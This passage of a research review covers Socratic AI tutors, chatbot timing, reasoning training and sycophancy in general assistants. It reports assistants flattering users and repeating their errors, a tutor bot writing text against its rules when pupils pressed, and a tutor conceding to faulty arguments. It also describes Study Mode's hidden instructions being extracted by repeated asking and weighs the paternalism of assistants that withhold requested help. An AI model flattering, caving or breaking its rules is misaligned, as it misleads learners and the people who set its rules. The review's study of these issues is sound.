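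The clearest difference was in what students talked about. On average, 62% of a student's on-task messages to MAIKE were about the ideas in her essay, compared with 48% for the plainer tutor. A randomly chosen student with MAIKE would have a higher share than a randomly chosen student with the other tutor about five times in eight. The margin of error for the gap runs from 2 to 30 points, and the gap is no longer statistically significant after the researchers correct for testing several measures. The figure also partly reflects what MAIKE asked, because any answer to a question about a student's argument counts as a message about ideas.

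No student wrote without a chatbot afterwards, so the gains are only in assisted performance. Favero and colleagues say they did not measure lasting learning, transfer or independent critical thinking.

Both chatbots refused to write the essay, so the trial can't show whether refusing is better than writing paragraphs on request. It also had no group that spent the hour revising alone, and some of the 40% would probably have improved their essays just by rereading them.

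### Talking about an idea and then changing the essay

To find habits that went with improvement, Favero and colleagues counted how often a message about ideas came before an edit that changed the essay's content. Students with MAIKE who did this more often tended to improve more. The correlation was 0.49, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. With the plainer tutor, the correlation was slightly negative.

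A student's gain was almost unrelated to how much she discussed ideas and to how often she made changes of substance. If the pattern is real, discussion helps an essay when it leads to a revision of substance. Discussing copying and learning would not improve the essay's ideas if the student then fixed only her commas.

But the researchers compared thirteen such measures, so one or two might stand out by chance. The two that stood out, this one and whether a student went back to discussing ideas after her first edit, measure nearly the same thing. The count also pairs each edit with the last idea the student mentioned, even if the edit was about something else. And keener students may revise more thoughtfully and write better final drafts. A proper test would randomly vary how hard the chatbot pushes students from discussion to revision, which is roughly what Favero and colleagues propose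 next.

### Gains in some studies and none in others

Su, Zhang and Feng (2026), in *Comparing the Impact of Pedagogy-Informed Custom and General-Purpose GAI Chatbots*, compared a Socratic chatbot, which asks questions, with an ordinary one that answers freely. Both used the same language model. In the study, 48 Hong Kong pupils aged 11 to 14 solved two science problems, one with each chatbot. One problem asked whether a tank would overflow after someone put a diamond in it. Pupils sent the Socratic chatbot more messages and more often worked through its steps, but tended to give the ordinary one orders. The quality of their solutions did not differ reliably between the two chatbots.

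That could be good news, because the ordinary chatbot could have supplied a whole solution, and pupils did as well without it while doing more of the thinking. But they had a chatbot available for both problems, so the study doesn't show whether the extra thinking made them better at measuring volumes.

Blasco and Charisi, in *The Impact of Large Language Models on Students*, tested 122 teenagers at two schools, one in Brussels and one in Seville. Students talked more with a Socratic chatbot than with one that gave direct answers, but the Socratic chatbot did not reliably improve their scores, and more students found it unhelpful. Students in general struggled to apply what they had learned to new situations when they no longer had the AI.

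The most favourable result comes from a trial in Iran. Namaziandost and Feng Teng (2026), in *AI-Supported Socratic Dialogue Agents vs. Generic AI Chatbots*, randomly assigned 90 male learners of English to a Socratic agent, a generic chatbot or no AI. The Socratic group gained more than the other two in critical thinking, argumentation, and beliefs about what knowledge is and how people justify it. Its lead over the group without AI matters most, but the trial was small, and the gains from Philosophy for Children were smaller in larger trials.

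*Non-Generative AI Socratic Support in EFL Argumentative Writing* (Wang, 2026) also found gains, with a much simpler tool. Wang's assistant only asked questions, which a teacher had scripted in advance. Over eight weeks, 65 first-year students at a Taiwanese university used it to revise their essays, while 38 others got the usual comments from classmates and the teacher. The students who used the assistant improved more at using evidence and answering counterarguments. They did no better at stating a position, perhaps because there was little room to improve.

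The comparison students were all in one class, so an unusual class or an unlucky timetable could explain part of Wang's result. Still, the result raises the possibility that a fixed, printed list of good questions could provide much of MAIKE's benefit. A trial of MAIKE ought to include students who revise with such a list.

Differences in practice time may explain some of the disagreement. Wang's students practised for eight weeks, whereas the Swiss students had about an hour with their chatbot and the Hong Kong pupils had 35 minutes for each problem. Kuhn and Crowell's students needed far longer than that to start criticising opposing views by themselves. The MAIKE study was also a harder test than the Iranian one, because its comparison tutor was a decent teaching tool.

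### Questions about problems that aren't there

A Socratic tutor for essays depends on finding real weaknesses, and language models sometimes find false ones. *Critical Inker* (Hugenroth, Danry and Maes, 2026) describes a tool, built at the MIT Media Lab, that maps an essay as a set of claims with reasons attached, then checks whether each reason supports its claim. On 100 pairs of statements that people had already judged, the model chosen for the tool was right 87% of the time. If it did equally well on essays, it would make about one wrong judgement in an essay with eight links between reasons and claims.

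The tool can either mark errors in red with explanations or ask the writer about them. When it asks, the writer has to put the problem in their own words before the tool adds a reminder to the text. Only seven people tried it, three with the markings and four with the questions. One of the four complained that the chatbot had asked about something the next sentences answered, but said that arguing over it had still encouraged them to develop the point.

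A mistaken question may therefore do less damage than a mistaken correction. If MAIKE asks a student how she knows something that she has already supported well, she can defend it, which is useful practice. The risk is greatest for a student who assumes the chatbot must have a reason for asking and deletes a good sentence. She can't check the reason because MAIKE doesn't show her its diagnosis. MAIKE runs on a small model so that schools can host it themselves, and a larger one would probably find fewer problems that aren't there.

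### Questions that lead

The idea that people reason better when an AI asks them questions than when it explains predates these tutors. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) asked 204 people whether the logic of socially divisive statements was valid. People were better at spotting flawed statements when an AI asked them questions than when an AI that was always right gave them explanations, or when they got no feedback.

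The questions were leading, though, because Danry and colleagues made them by rephrasing the AI's information about each statement. Suppose the statement is that crime rose after a new mayor took office, so the mayor caused the rise. An explanation might tell the reader that something else could have changed at the same time, while a question might ask her whether anything else did. The question already contains the objection, so she only has to agree with it. She still takes a small step that the explanation would have taken for her, which may be why the questions worked better. But the experiment measured how people judged statements with the AI's help, not whether they would think to ask about other causes by themselves.

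Leading questions are also a problem when there is no right answer to lead to. *When AI only asks* (Westbye, 2026) cites a Norwegian study of fifth-graders who wrote stories with a chatbot that was supposed to help them reflect. The chatbot introduced characters and plots that some of the children hadn't planned, and one of them told it, "It is my story, not yours!" In an essay about euthanasia, the same thing could happen less visibly. A chatbot that kept asking about the dangers of abuse, and never about the suffering of patients, would push the writer to one side without stating an opinion. MAIKE asks about weaknesses in whichever position the student takes. This avoids steering the student only if the chatbot is equally hard on both positions, which Favero and colleagues did not test.

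A tutor can also fail by following the student instead of leading her. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies*, had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, tutor simulated students who defended a faulty argument from a US presidential debate. When given only simple instructions to act as an educator, GPT-4o held its position in only 9% of conversations. Adding a warning about this and other common failings raised the figure to 48%.

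The paper's own tutor, LFTutor, held its position in 88% of cases. It keeps a list of the points in dispute, uses one teaching strategy at a time, and has a second model check that each reply follows the strategy. GPT-4o also played the students, and another language model was the judge, so these figures are better evidence of the tutors' consistency than of how well they teach. Newer models may give way less easily, but a tutor that accepts bad reasoning as soon as a student insists on it isn't questioning her usefully.

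### Tired and angry pupils

Answering question after question is hard work for students. Westbye studied 17 Norwegian pupils aged 13 and 14 who prepared to describe their hometown by chatting for 45 minutes with a chatbot that only asked questions. Some enjoyed it. One girl first said her town was nothing special, but went on to describe the smell of bark after rain and a sledging hill that ended on the football field. Others gave one-word answers, and one swore at the chatbot and told it to write the text. Two pupils asked the chatbot a total of seven times to write for them.

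Pupils readily answered questions about what they could see, hear or remember, and those answers gave them something to think about. Questions about what a place meant to them often failed if they came too early. When asked how the sounds and smells of the sea had affected him, one boy wrote that they "did nothing". A girl said little about how a kindergarten trip felt, but later explained at length that a particular place mattered to her because she met her friends there in summer. With only 17 pupils in one class and no comparison group, the study describes how such conversations go but does not measure the chatbot's effect. The pupils wrote their descriptions afterwards without the chatbot, but Westbye analysed only the conversations.

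A method that annoys students can still work, since people often dislike exercise that does them good. The Swiss students rated MAIKE about as well as the plainer tutor, even though MAIKE typically took 18 seconds to reply instead of 4. But they had no easier chatbot to use instead.

In trials beforehand, the Norwegian class's chatbot also sometimes broke its rules and wrote text when pupils kept asking. It stopped doing so once the pupils pasted the rules into the conversation themselves, where everyone could see them.

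### When a learner needs an explanation first

Questions can bring out only what a student already knows or can work out. The Swiss essay topic suited MAIKE because every 17-year-old has experience of learning and most have used AI. If the essay had been about the causes of the First World War, questions could not have taught the alliance system to a student who had never heard of it. Similarly, a student who has never seen a good rebuttal may not understand how to respond when asked about opposing views.

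Blasco and Charisi also found some evidence that explanations help. In another part of their study, students guessed the value of the coins in a jar after seeing an AI's estimate. Those who also saw how the AI had reached its estimate guessed more accurately. The task was simple and the students had the AI's help while doing it, so the result doesn't show that explanations teach more than questions do. EU Policy Lab's *When AI meets the classroom* (2025), a European Commission summary of the study, sensibly says that questioning that motivates one student may frustrate another.

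LFTutor mixes the two methods. Suppose a man believes that a candidate is unfit for office because her friend was involved in a scandal. If he asks what is wrong with that, LFTutor explains that the friend's conduct is not hers. If he then insists without giving any evidence, it asks for some. If he gives evidence that doesn't connect to his conclusion, it asks what connects them. It waits until he has a complete argument with a clear flaw before it refutes it.

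Twenty people argued with both LFTutor and a GPT-4o tutor given simple instructions, and rated LFTutor as more helpful for understanding fallacies (4.2 out of 5, against 3.4). Shi and colleagues compared LFTutor with the weaker of their two ordinary tutors, and they did not test whether participants could spot a fallacy in a new speech afterwards. The order in which LFTutor uses its methods is plausible but still needs that test.

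Wang draws a similar lesson from the Taiwanese classes, where some students came to rely on the assistant's prompts. She recommends teaching argument directly alongside the questions and withdrawing the questions as students improve. MAIKE's instructions are also meant to lead students to eventually ask themselves such questions, much as Vygotsky described. But MAIKE keeps its notes on a student for only one session, and it asks another eight questions about every new draft, however good the student has become. To count as scaffolding, the questions would have to stop at some point. By a student's third essay, for example, MAIKE could ask her to mark her weakest sentence and write a question about it before showing her any of its own questions.

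## Thinking first and asking the AI afterwards

MAIKE and ArguBot work only because their designers changed how a chatbot replies. Most people use ordinary assistants that answer whatever they ask, but they can still choose when to open one, and they can learn something about reasoning first.

### Waiting before asking

Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) tested the timing of AI use in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*. They recruited 393 Americans online and asked them to imagine that they sat on a city council. A company had contaminated the city's water and was offering to deal with the problem if the city dropped its lawsuits and gave up future claims. Participants had to decide whether to accept and explain why in an essay, using seven documents. These included a leaked estimate of the cleanup costs, a campaign group's pamphlet and an irrelevant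 interview with the company's founder.

About half the participants had ten minutes, which had felt rushed in earlier trials, and the rest had thirty. Within each group, the researchers randomly assigned people to have a GPT-4o chatbot for the first third of the time, the last third, the whole time or not at all. The chatbot had all seven documents.

An essay earned a point for each valid argument, each document it cited and each judgement about whether a source was trustworthy. It lost a point for each invented fact, writing error or repetition. A language model marked the essays, and one of the researchers checked 100 of them and mostly agreed with its marks. The researchers measured myside bias as the difference between the number of arguments for the deal and the number against, so an essay with five arguments against and none in favour would score 5.

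| Averages | Chatbot at the start | Chatbot throughout | Chatbot at the end | No chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay score, 10 minutes | 3.8 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| Essay score, 30 minutes | 4.5 | 4.7 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Valid arguments, 30 minutes | 4.6 | 4.4 | 5.3 | 5.1 |
| Myside bias, 30 minutes | 3.8 | 3.3 | 3.4 | 4.4 |

When people had ten minutes, those who had the chatbot from the start wrote the best essays, and those who got it for the last three minutes wrote the worst. The first group reliably beat only the second, and its lead over people with no chatbot could be due to chance. More than a third of those who had the chatbot only at the start used it mainly to summarise the documents, and 38% of those who got it for the last three minutes hardly used it.

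With thirty minutes, people who began alone finished about a point ahead. None of those gaps is large enough on its own to rule out chance, so the researchers overstate the result when they say that early access "impaired" performance. Their finding about extra time is firmer. Twenty more minutes added at least 3 points for people who began alone, 1.2 for people with the chatbot throughout and 0.7 for people who had it only at the start.

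A shortage of ideas doesn't explain why people who began with the chatbot gained so little from the extra time. Over thirty minutes, people who had the chatbot throughout received 6.7 valid arguments from it on average, but their essays contained only 4.4. They also went back to fewer documents while writing, 2.4 compared with 3.6 for people with no chatbot.

Zhi and colleagues think the chatbot's early replies anchored people and kept them from looking further. Most people had asked it only to summarise or clarify, not to make the decision. Those who had the chatbot for the first ten minutes then worked alone for twenty, as long as the late group worked before getting theirs, yet they scored lowest. They may also have stopped trying because they already had a decent draft and everyone earned a flat fee. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

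Late access to the chatbot reduced myside bias without reducing the number of arguments. But even people with late access gave few arguments for the side they argued less. If every valid argument was either for or against the deal, the averages imply that they gave about 0.9 such arguments each, compared with about 0.4 for people without a chatbot and 0.5 for people who had it throughout.

Of the 48 people who had thirty minutes and late access to the chatbot, 15 became less one-sided during the last ten minutes. Eight of them had written only arguments against the deal and then added about two in its favour, and these arguments also appeared in the chatbot's replies. One asked the chatbot whether the city should accept, got a list of pros and cons, and copied the point that the deal would bring financial relief. The balance came at least partly from the chatbot, and the experiment doesn't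 show whether these people would look for the other side's case next time.

When people wrote without a chatbot, myside bias rose from 2.5 in the ten-minute essays to 4.4 in the thirty-minute ones, largely because people found more arguments for the side they had already chosen. Mercier and Sperber would expect this of someone reasoning with nobody to object.

Zhi and colleagues, like others, propose that an assistant ask for the user's first attempt before helping. They add that it should find out how much time the user has, because people in a hurry gained nothing from waiting for help.

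### Training in cause and effect

*Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?* (Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which training came before AI use. In November 2025, 1,053 first-year students at Bocconi University in Milan took part during an ordinary class. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to training in causal reasoning, access to ChatGPT (running GPT-4o), both or neither.

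The training was a short game with twelve two-option questions about policies in an imaginary city. It taught students to lay out a chain of causes and effects, explain why each step should happen, and state when the claim would be wrong. To take an invented example, suppose the city makes its buses free to reduce traffic. A trained student would explain that drivers will switch because the bus now costs less than parking, and add that the plan will fail in districts where no bus runs. The game gave worked examples and explained the right answer after every question. Students without the training answered questions about the same city but got no examples or feedback.

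Everyone then wrote about 180 words of advice on how to make former students more aware of the university's merchandise and more likely to buy it. Three trained master's students, who did not know which group each student was in, marked the answers from 1 to 5. Students with neither the training nor ChatGPT averaged 2.2, those with only the training 2.1, those with only ChatGPT 3.1 and those with both 3.0.

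The researchers also used language models to measure other features of the answers. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much each group differed from students who received neither treatment.

| Feature of the answer | Training | ChatGPT | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of ideas | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Distance from other students' ideas | 0.5 | about 0 | 0.5 |
| Steps that follow from one another | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
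| Reasons why the advice should work | 0.6 | about 0 | 0.8 |
| Conditions under which it would fail | 0.8 | about 0 | 1.1 |

ChatGPT gave students more ideas and better-organised answers, and brought their advice closer to what three experts had written. The training made their ideas more varied and their explanations more careful. Students who had ChatGPT and the training got both sets of benefits, and their logic improved by more than the two separate effects added together.

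The training didn't raise marks because the marking scheme didn't measure what the training taught. Top marks went to answers with many channels and tactics, such as reunion events, anniversary collections and referral schemes, which a chatbot is good at listing. Answers that said when the advice might fail tended to get lower marks, as did answers unlike everyone else's. ChatGPT's answers had more ideas and were more coherent, which explains part of their advantage, but roughly two-fifths of it remained after the researchers also accounted for writing style.

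The large effects are convincing, but the small ones are less certain than they look. The study had only 13 classes, three or four in each group, and the researchers analysed smaller sets of students within a class as if they had assigned each set separately. Two versions of the paper differ on one of the small effects. In the abstract of the Centre for Economic Policy Research version, Asirvatham and colleagues write that neither treatment harms any outcome, but the version on OpenAI's website reports that the training alone lowered marks by 0.11 points. With so few classes, a drop that small could well be due to chance.

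Four of the twelve authors have ties to OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Two work there, another worked on the study while then an employee, and the fourth worked on it as a paid contractor. The human marking and the researchers' preregistered plan give some protection against bias. But an OpenAI model, GPT-5, scored the logic, reasons and conditions in texts that another OpenAI model had helped to write.

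Asirvatham and colleagues infer that students keep using a skill they have learned even when an AI could do the work, though they acknowledge that they did not trace how students arrived at their answers. *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026), OpenAI's public summary, goes further and says that students were not simply handing their assignments to the AI. But a trained student might have typed "say why this would work and when it would fail" and pasted in the result, which takes some understanding but much less than working out the reasons herself. The researchers had also reminded trained students, just before they started, to use what the game had taught them.

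In the university's announcement, *Better evaluations with ChatGPT. Critical thinking broadens ideas*, Renda concludes that the spread of language models calls for even more teaching of basic principles. That may be right, but a game played minutes before the task is weak evidence for changing the curriculum.

Training can also aim to change how people see the AI. In *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap, who all had Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Half learned to treat Copilot as a "thought partner" by giving it context and following up on its replies, and the other half learned about its features. Everyone was then asked to write a response to three concerns about AI at the company. The thought-partner group averaged 18.1 out of 20 and the others 17.3, a difference that could easily be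 chance. More of the thought-partner group got full marks (77%, compared with 62%), but the researchers chose that measure after seeing that two-thirds of all the documents had full marks. Only 45% of the thought-partner group handed in a document, compared with 63% of the others, so those who did may have been the keener ones. The thought-partner group also worked in the afternoon and the others in the morning. All five researchers work for Microsoft, and they tested no one without Copilot.

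### When the chatbot is gone

The Bocconi trial did not measure students' reasoning after they lost access to ChatGPT. Every result comes from the one piece of advice, and afterwards students only filled in a survey about their attitudes and how they had worked. Asirvatham and colleagues say they can't tell whether students learned anything that lasted or handed in "output they procured without acquiring anything".

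The higher marks measure only assisted performance, so they don't settle this question. Among the 97 board-game players who had an assistant in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, those who did better with it tended to do worse alone afterwards (a correlation of −0.31).

Zhi and colleagues came closer to testing people alone. After the essay, participants summarised the documents from memory without the chatbot. Among those who had thirty minutes, people who had used the chatbot throughout remembered 2.0 of the seven documents, compared with 3.0 for people who had never had it. They were also worse at judging which sources to trust, getting 34% right against 44%. The groups did about equally well at telling true statements about the documents from false ones. These tests measured what people had learned from one set of documents and did not test how well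 they would reason about new ones.

Some other studies varied the order of work and then tested people alone. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of how academic fields use language models, summarises a maths experiment by Harsh Kumar, who also worked on the essay experiment, and colleagues. People who read an AI's explanation did better on later test questions than people who saw only the right answer, and they gained most if they had tried the problem first.

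*When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) describes a study in which people who came up with their own ideas before using ChatGPT to develop and evaluate them did best on a later task they did alone. It also describes an essay-writing study by Kosmyna and colleagues, in which people who had written alone before using a model seemed to remember their work better than people who had started with the model, though that comparison involved only 18 people. The paper concludes that learning may depend on when people use the AI and whether they have already made an attempt themselves.

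Trying first plausibly helps because someone who has attempted a problem knows where she got stuck, so the explanation answers a question she already has. But the maths result is about solving problems, and the essay-writing result is about memory. To find out whether trying first also improves judgement in a dispute, researchers would have to give Zhi and colleagues' participants a second dispute a week later, without a chatbot. The four Bocconi groups would suit this test even better, because it could show whether students who had both the training and ChatGPT reason as well without ChatGPT as students who had only the training.

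## How general-purpose assistants behave by default

By 2026 ChatGPT alone had a billion weekly users, while a tutor such as MAIKE has reached a few dozen students in a trial. Most people therefore meet AI through a general assistant, and its default response to a bare request affects far more people than any classroom prototype does. By default, it mostly gives the answer. The Hechinger Report describes April 2025 data from Anthropic in which university students asked the company's assistant, Claude, for direct answers almost half the time, with little back-and-forth. They most often used it for creating and analysing, which teachers usually count as higher kinds of thinking.

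### Learning modes

In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each added a mode that guides users instead of giving them answers. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) announced Study Mode in July for free and paying users. The mode replies with hints, quizzes and guiding questions suited to the user's level.

OpenAI built Study Mode by writing extra instructions for its existing models. It did not publish them, but the software developer Simon Willison (2025) obtained what he thinks is the real text by asking ChatGPT for it in several ways and getting the same reply each time. The instructions tell the model to ask about the user's goals and school level, build on what the user already knows, and check after a hard part that the user can restate the idea. The main rule is "DO NOT DO THE USER'S WORK FOR THEM." The model may also explain, run practice rounds or ask the user to teach it, so Study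 Mode is less strict than a chatbot that only asks questions.

Anthropic introduced Learning Mode in April 2025, in an edition of Claude for universities. In August it let all users choose a similar style from a menu. Google added Guided Learning to its Gemini chatbot the same month.

All three depend on the user choosing them. In ChatGPT, a student has to pick "Study and learn" from the tools menu, and she can switch it off in the middle of a conversation, which OpenAI advertises as flexibility. If she is stuck after the third hint, she can turn the mode off and have the solution a few seconds later. BGR's *ChatGPT's Study Mode Only Works If You Stop Cheating* reports that OpenAI gave parents no way to lock a child into the mode.

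There is little evidence about what learning modes do for people who use them by choice. Google's trial of Guided Learning in Sierra Leone took place in school lessons, so it is weak evidence of how the mode would affect a teenager alone at home. OpenAI's announcement included praise from early testers, one of them a student who finally understood a difficult idea in machine learning after a three-hour session. That is encouraging, but few people will spend three hours on one idea.

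OpenAI said at the launch that it planned to train this behaviour into its main models. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for the following year, up to August 2026, list many changes to ChatGPT's tone, length and speed, but not that one. In the trial it published in 2026, Google still treated Guided Learning as a separate mode. More than a year after the launches, users who wanted an assistant to ask them questions still had to request it.

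### Students who avoid the harder tool

Some students prefer AI that gives them answers to AI that makes them reason. Lixiang Yan, the Tsinghua University researcher who led the experiment with disguised AI teammates, saw this in his own teaching, according to a 2026 *Nature* article summarised in a Chinese newspaper (Zhang Jiaxin, 2026, *AI与人*, "AI and people"). Yan had built an online course with AI agents and found that an agent could also take it, doing all the assignments and joining the discussions. He offered students AI tools that kept asking them to explain their reasoning and compare answers, but some avoided these tools because they took longer, and preferred to get answers from ChatGPT.

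Zhang gives no figures, so "some" could mean a handful or half the class, but teachers elsewhere describe the same thing. In *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026), a physics lecturer describes building a Socratic chatbot for a class of about fifteen. The lecturer found it excellent for students who were willing to engage but useless for those who wanted the answer, because "an unguardrailed model is two browser tabs away". *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a British trial of LearnLM, Google's tutoring model, in which human tutors checked the AI's messages before they were sent. One tutor said that students quite often got frustrated and lost interest in the question, so the tutor overrode the AI.

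Students may want quick answers because they are short of time, not just because they are lazy. *From Answer Generators to Reasoning Facilitators* (2026) describes the design of a maths tutor for students preparing for high-stakes exams. Under severe time pressure, these students resisted sequences of Socratic questions that they could not skip, which is reasonable when they have many problems to finish. They also recognised the limits of quick help, describing a gap between following a worked example and solving a variation later. The designers responded with a layered interface that orients the student quickly and leaves the slower reasoning for afterwards.

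Teachers who design assistants for their own classes do not always make them ask questions either. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports that 19 classes had Socratic coaches that withheld answers, while 25 had assistants that explained concepts or looked up deadlines on demand.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI's published rules for its models, the *Model Spec* (October 2025 version), rank instructions by authority. Nobody can override the top level. The bottom level consists of guidelines, which a model may set aside based on context alone. For example, a user's request for a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing. OpenAI puts as many rules as it can at the bottom level to give users the most control and "avoid being paternalistic". Models should do what users ask unless a higher rule forbids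 it.

OpenAI explains why it sets defaults with an example close to this report's subject. When someone asks for a piece of code and says nothing else, the assistant could explain the code in detail or simply hand over something that runs. OpenAI thinks a model can't always work out which to do from broad principles, so it writes down a default and lets people change it.

The same revision added a top-level section on dependence, "Respect real-world ties". It discourages anything that could isolate users or make them rely emotionally on the assistant. Its examples cover closeness, relationship advice and loneliness, but not the loss of skills, such as a student no longer being able to draft a paragraph alone. OpenAI does address flattery, telling its models that they are there to help users, not to always agree with them. In August 2026 it also clarified how models should handle false or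 unsupported premises. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) commits OpenAI to putting users' benefit ahead of revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site".

Anthropic deals with intellectual dependence more directly in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values and behaviour it wants from its general models. Anthropic accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, in which case Claude should just write it. This changes if they have said they want to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it is bad for them. Anthropic also wants Claude to encourage independent thinking over reliance on itself. It hopes people will return to Claude as they would to a trusted friend, because it is good for them, not out of compulsion. But it also warns against lecturing people who have not asked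 for it.

The difference matters less in practice. When a stranger asks for an argument and gives no reason, an assistant following either company's rules has no sign that she wants to improve, so it would naturally write the argument. The rules are also only aims. OpenAI says its released models do not yet fully reflect the *Model Spec*, and Anthropic says in *Claude's new constitution* that the constitution directly shapes Claude's training but that Claude may not always live up to it.

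### Training on approval

Companies train assistants partly on people's approval. In the usual method, people compare two replies to the same message and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the company adjusts the assistant to produce replies that the second model scores highly. Some companies also use users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Raters make these judgements immediately, but learning takes time. Tania Lombrozo, a Princeton psychologist quoted in the *Nature* article, says that methods that feel slow and effortful, such as testing yourself or summarising from memory, usually lead to better understanding than a quick search or asking an AI. In the Turkish maths trial, students who used the answer-giving assistant did not notice that they had learned less. A rater who wanted a paragraph and got a question will probably prefer the paragraph,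 so training on approval should push assistants towards answering, though this is an inference. To test it directly, researchers could train one copy of a model on immediate ratings and another on how well its users did on their own a month later.

The effect on flattery is better documented. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model had become excessively agreeable. The company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that limited *sycophancy*, the tendency to put agreeing with or flattering users ahead of accuracy. Users' preferences shape other defaults too. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened the time its reasoning model spent on a standard reply after observing that people preferred faster responses. The company does not always choose what keeps people reading, though,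 and two months later it cut back on ending replies with teasers such as "You'll never believe…"

Many people fear that a sycophantic assistant will push users further towards whatever they already think. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested this with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, including investing money, forecasting the stock market and supporting a public policy. Each person made ten decisions. In one, they had money to share with someone else, and first said whether they leaned towards sending little or a substantial amount. Then they either decided without help, chatted with an ordinary AI, or chatted with one told to be more sycophantic.

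The ordinary AI was sycophantic. It gave people 63% more arguments for the side they leaned towards than against it, and it was more flattering than critical in all 30 tasks. Yet it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations on average. If people had simply absorbed what it told them, those who leaned towards sending little would have sent even less and the generous even more. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann had asked to predict the result, 82% expected the groups to move apart.

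The more sycophantic AI reduced this effect, but even its users ended up no further apart than people who had no AI. Conlon and Schwardmann think people expect some flattery and discount it, but still learn from the facts and objections that come with it. Consistent with this, choices converged more when the AI gave a larger share of opposing arguments and more facts. They also converged more among people who used AI at least weekly, and so had more practice at discounting flattery.

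This is encouraging about decisions made with an AI, and should ease the worst fears about flattery, but it is less encouraging about reasoning. The effect was no larger when people chatted for longer or when the AI asked them more questions, so the benefit seems to have come from information the AI supplied rather than from extra thought. On tasks with a correct answer, people did slightly better with the AI (0.12 standard deviations), and on all tasks they were more confident that they had chosen well. Conlon and Schwardmann did not have people decide again later without the AI. Two people's choices can also move closer together without both improving.

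Average results can hide the harm sycophancy does to some people. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) had 60 people with little experience of chatbots rank items for survival in an emergency, discuss their ranking with GPT-4o, and then rank the items again. People who started with worse rankings got worse advice. The chatbot repeated some of their mistakes back to them, and the more mistakes it repeated, the worse their final rankings were.

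Everyone had done two such tasks beforehand, and then half learned ways to resist sycophancy, such as leaving their own opinions out of a prompt and asking for criticism. The chatbot then became less likely to put a wrong item in exactly the position the user had given it. But it repeated as many wrong items as before, and people's final rankings were no better than those of a group taught general prompting tips. The study was small, people with weak rankings may also have written vaguer messages, and OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

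Koyuturk and colleagues add that some of this apparent flattery may come from a language model's tendency to reuse whatever is already in the conversation. If so, a company could stop training on approval and still have an assistant that echoes its users. Thinking before asking an AI is still good advice, but someone who wants a second opinion should probably not share her own until the AI has replied.

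Whether users want sycophancy is less clear. People in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment found the more sycophantic AI less useful and less enjoyable, and were slightly less keen to use it again. But in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that people trusted a flattering AI more and were more willing to use it again, even though it left them less willing to repair a quarrel. Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering AI with one that pushed back, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary, mildly flattering AI with an extremely flattering one. People may like some validation but tire of too much, which would give companies little reason to make assistants either more or less sycophantic. When Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models, they found no sign that newer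 ones were more sycophantic.

### The case against making people think

An assistant that receives an ambiguous request can answer it directly, ask the user what kind of help she wants, or question her about the problem before helping. Nearly all general assistants now answer directly. Questioning users about the problem first looks best for their reasoning, but there is a serious objection to it.

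One objection to assistants that question users before helping them is that this is paternalistic. An adult asks for something legal and harmless, and the assistant withholds it because it has decided she needs the practice. Most people who want something written are not trying to learn to write. A shop owner disputing a parking fine wants the fine cancelled. A man applying for a disability benefit may have used up his energy for the day finding the form. Treating them as pupils wastes their time and insults them, and the assistant can't tell which users want to learn.

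OpenAI gives the companies that build on its models wide latitude, trusting that those who restrict their users too much "will be less competitive in an open market". A general assistant that insists on asking questions faces the same problem. Yan's students would not use a demanding tool that their own lecturer gave them, so adults with a free choice are unlikely to put up with one. Its demands will not protect the people who leave because of them.

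What a person wants from an assistant in the moment may not be what she wants on reflection. People pay trainers to make them lift weights, and it isn't paternalistic for the trainer to refuse to lift the weights for them. A physics lecturer compares an AI that does homework to a forklift at the gym, which is stronger than the student will ever be and "beside the point". Some users seem to regret their reliance. In a 2026 survey of more than 8,000 students in higher education that Zhang cites, about a fifth of those who used AI said they found it harder to solve problems without it. In Tanprasert and colleagues' experiment, most of the students who valued a challenge preferred the stricter chatbot. When a request is ambiguous, an assistant that answers directly is making a choice on the user's behalf just as much as one that asks a question.

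The reply is right about people who would endorse the friction, but it gives an assistant no way to identify them. Four-fifths of the AI users in that survey reported no such difficulty, and a person who finds it harder to work alone may still not want her assistant to do anything about it. An assistant that acts on a guess about what she would want on reflection is being paternalistic again. Anthropic's rule lets Claude infer that a user's dependence is bad for her, which risks the same paternalism unless Claude bases the inference on something she has said.

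The best solution is to let people decide in advance, when they are calm. A student could tell her assistant in September not to write her essays, and make the setting take a day to switch off. Economists call this a *commitment device*. It would not be paternalistic, because she would have chosen the restriction herself, and it would still be in place the night before a deadline. The companies instead designed their learning modes to be as easy to leave as to enter.

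The objection to paternalism is weakest for children, because parents and schools already make choices for them. Locking them into a learning mode would be easy to defend. OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 in December 2025, but its summary of them covers dangers such as self-harm and risky activities, not homework.

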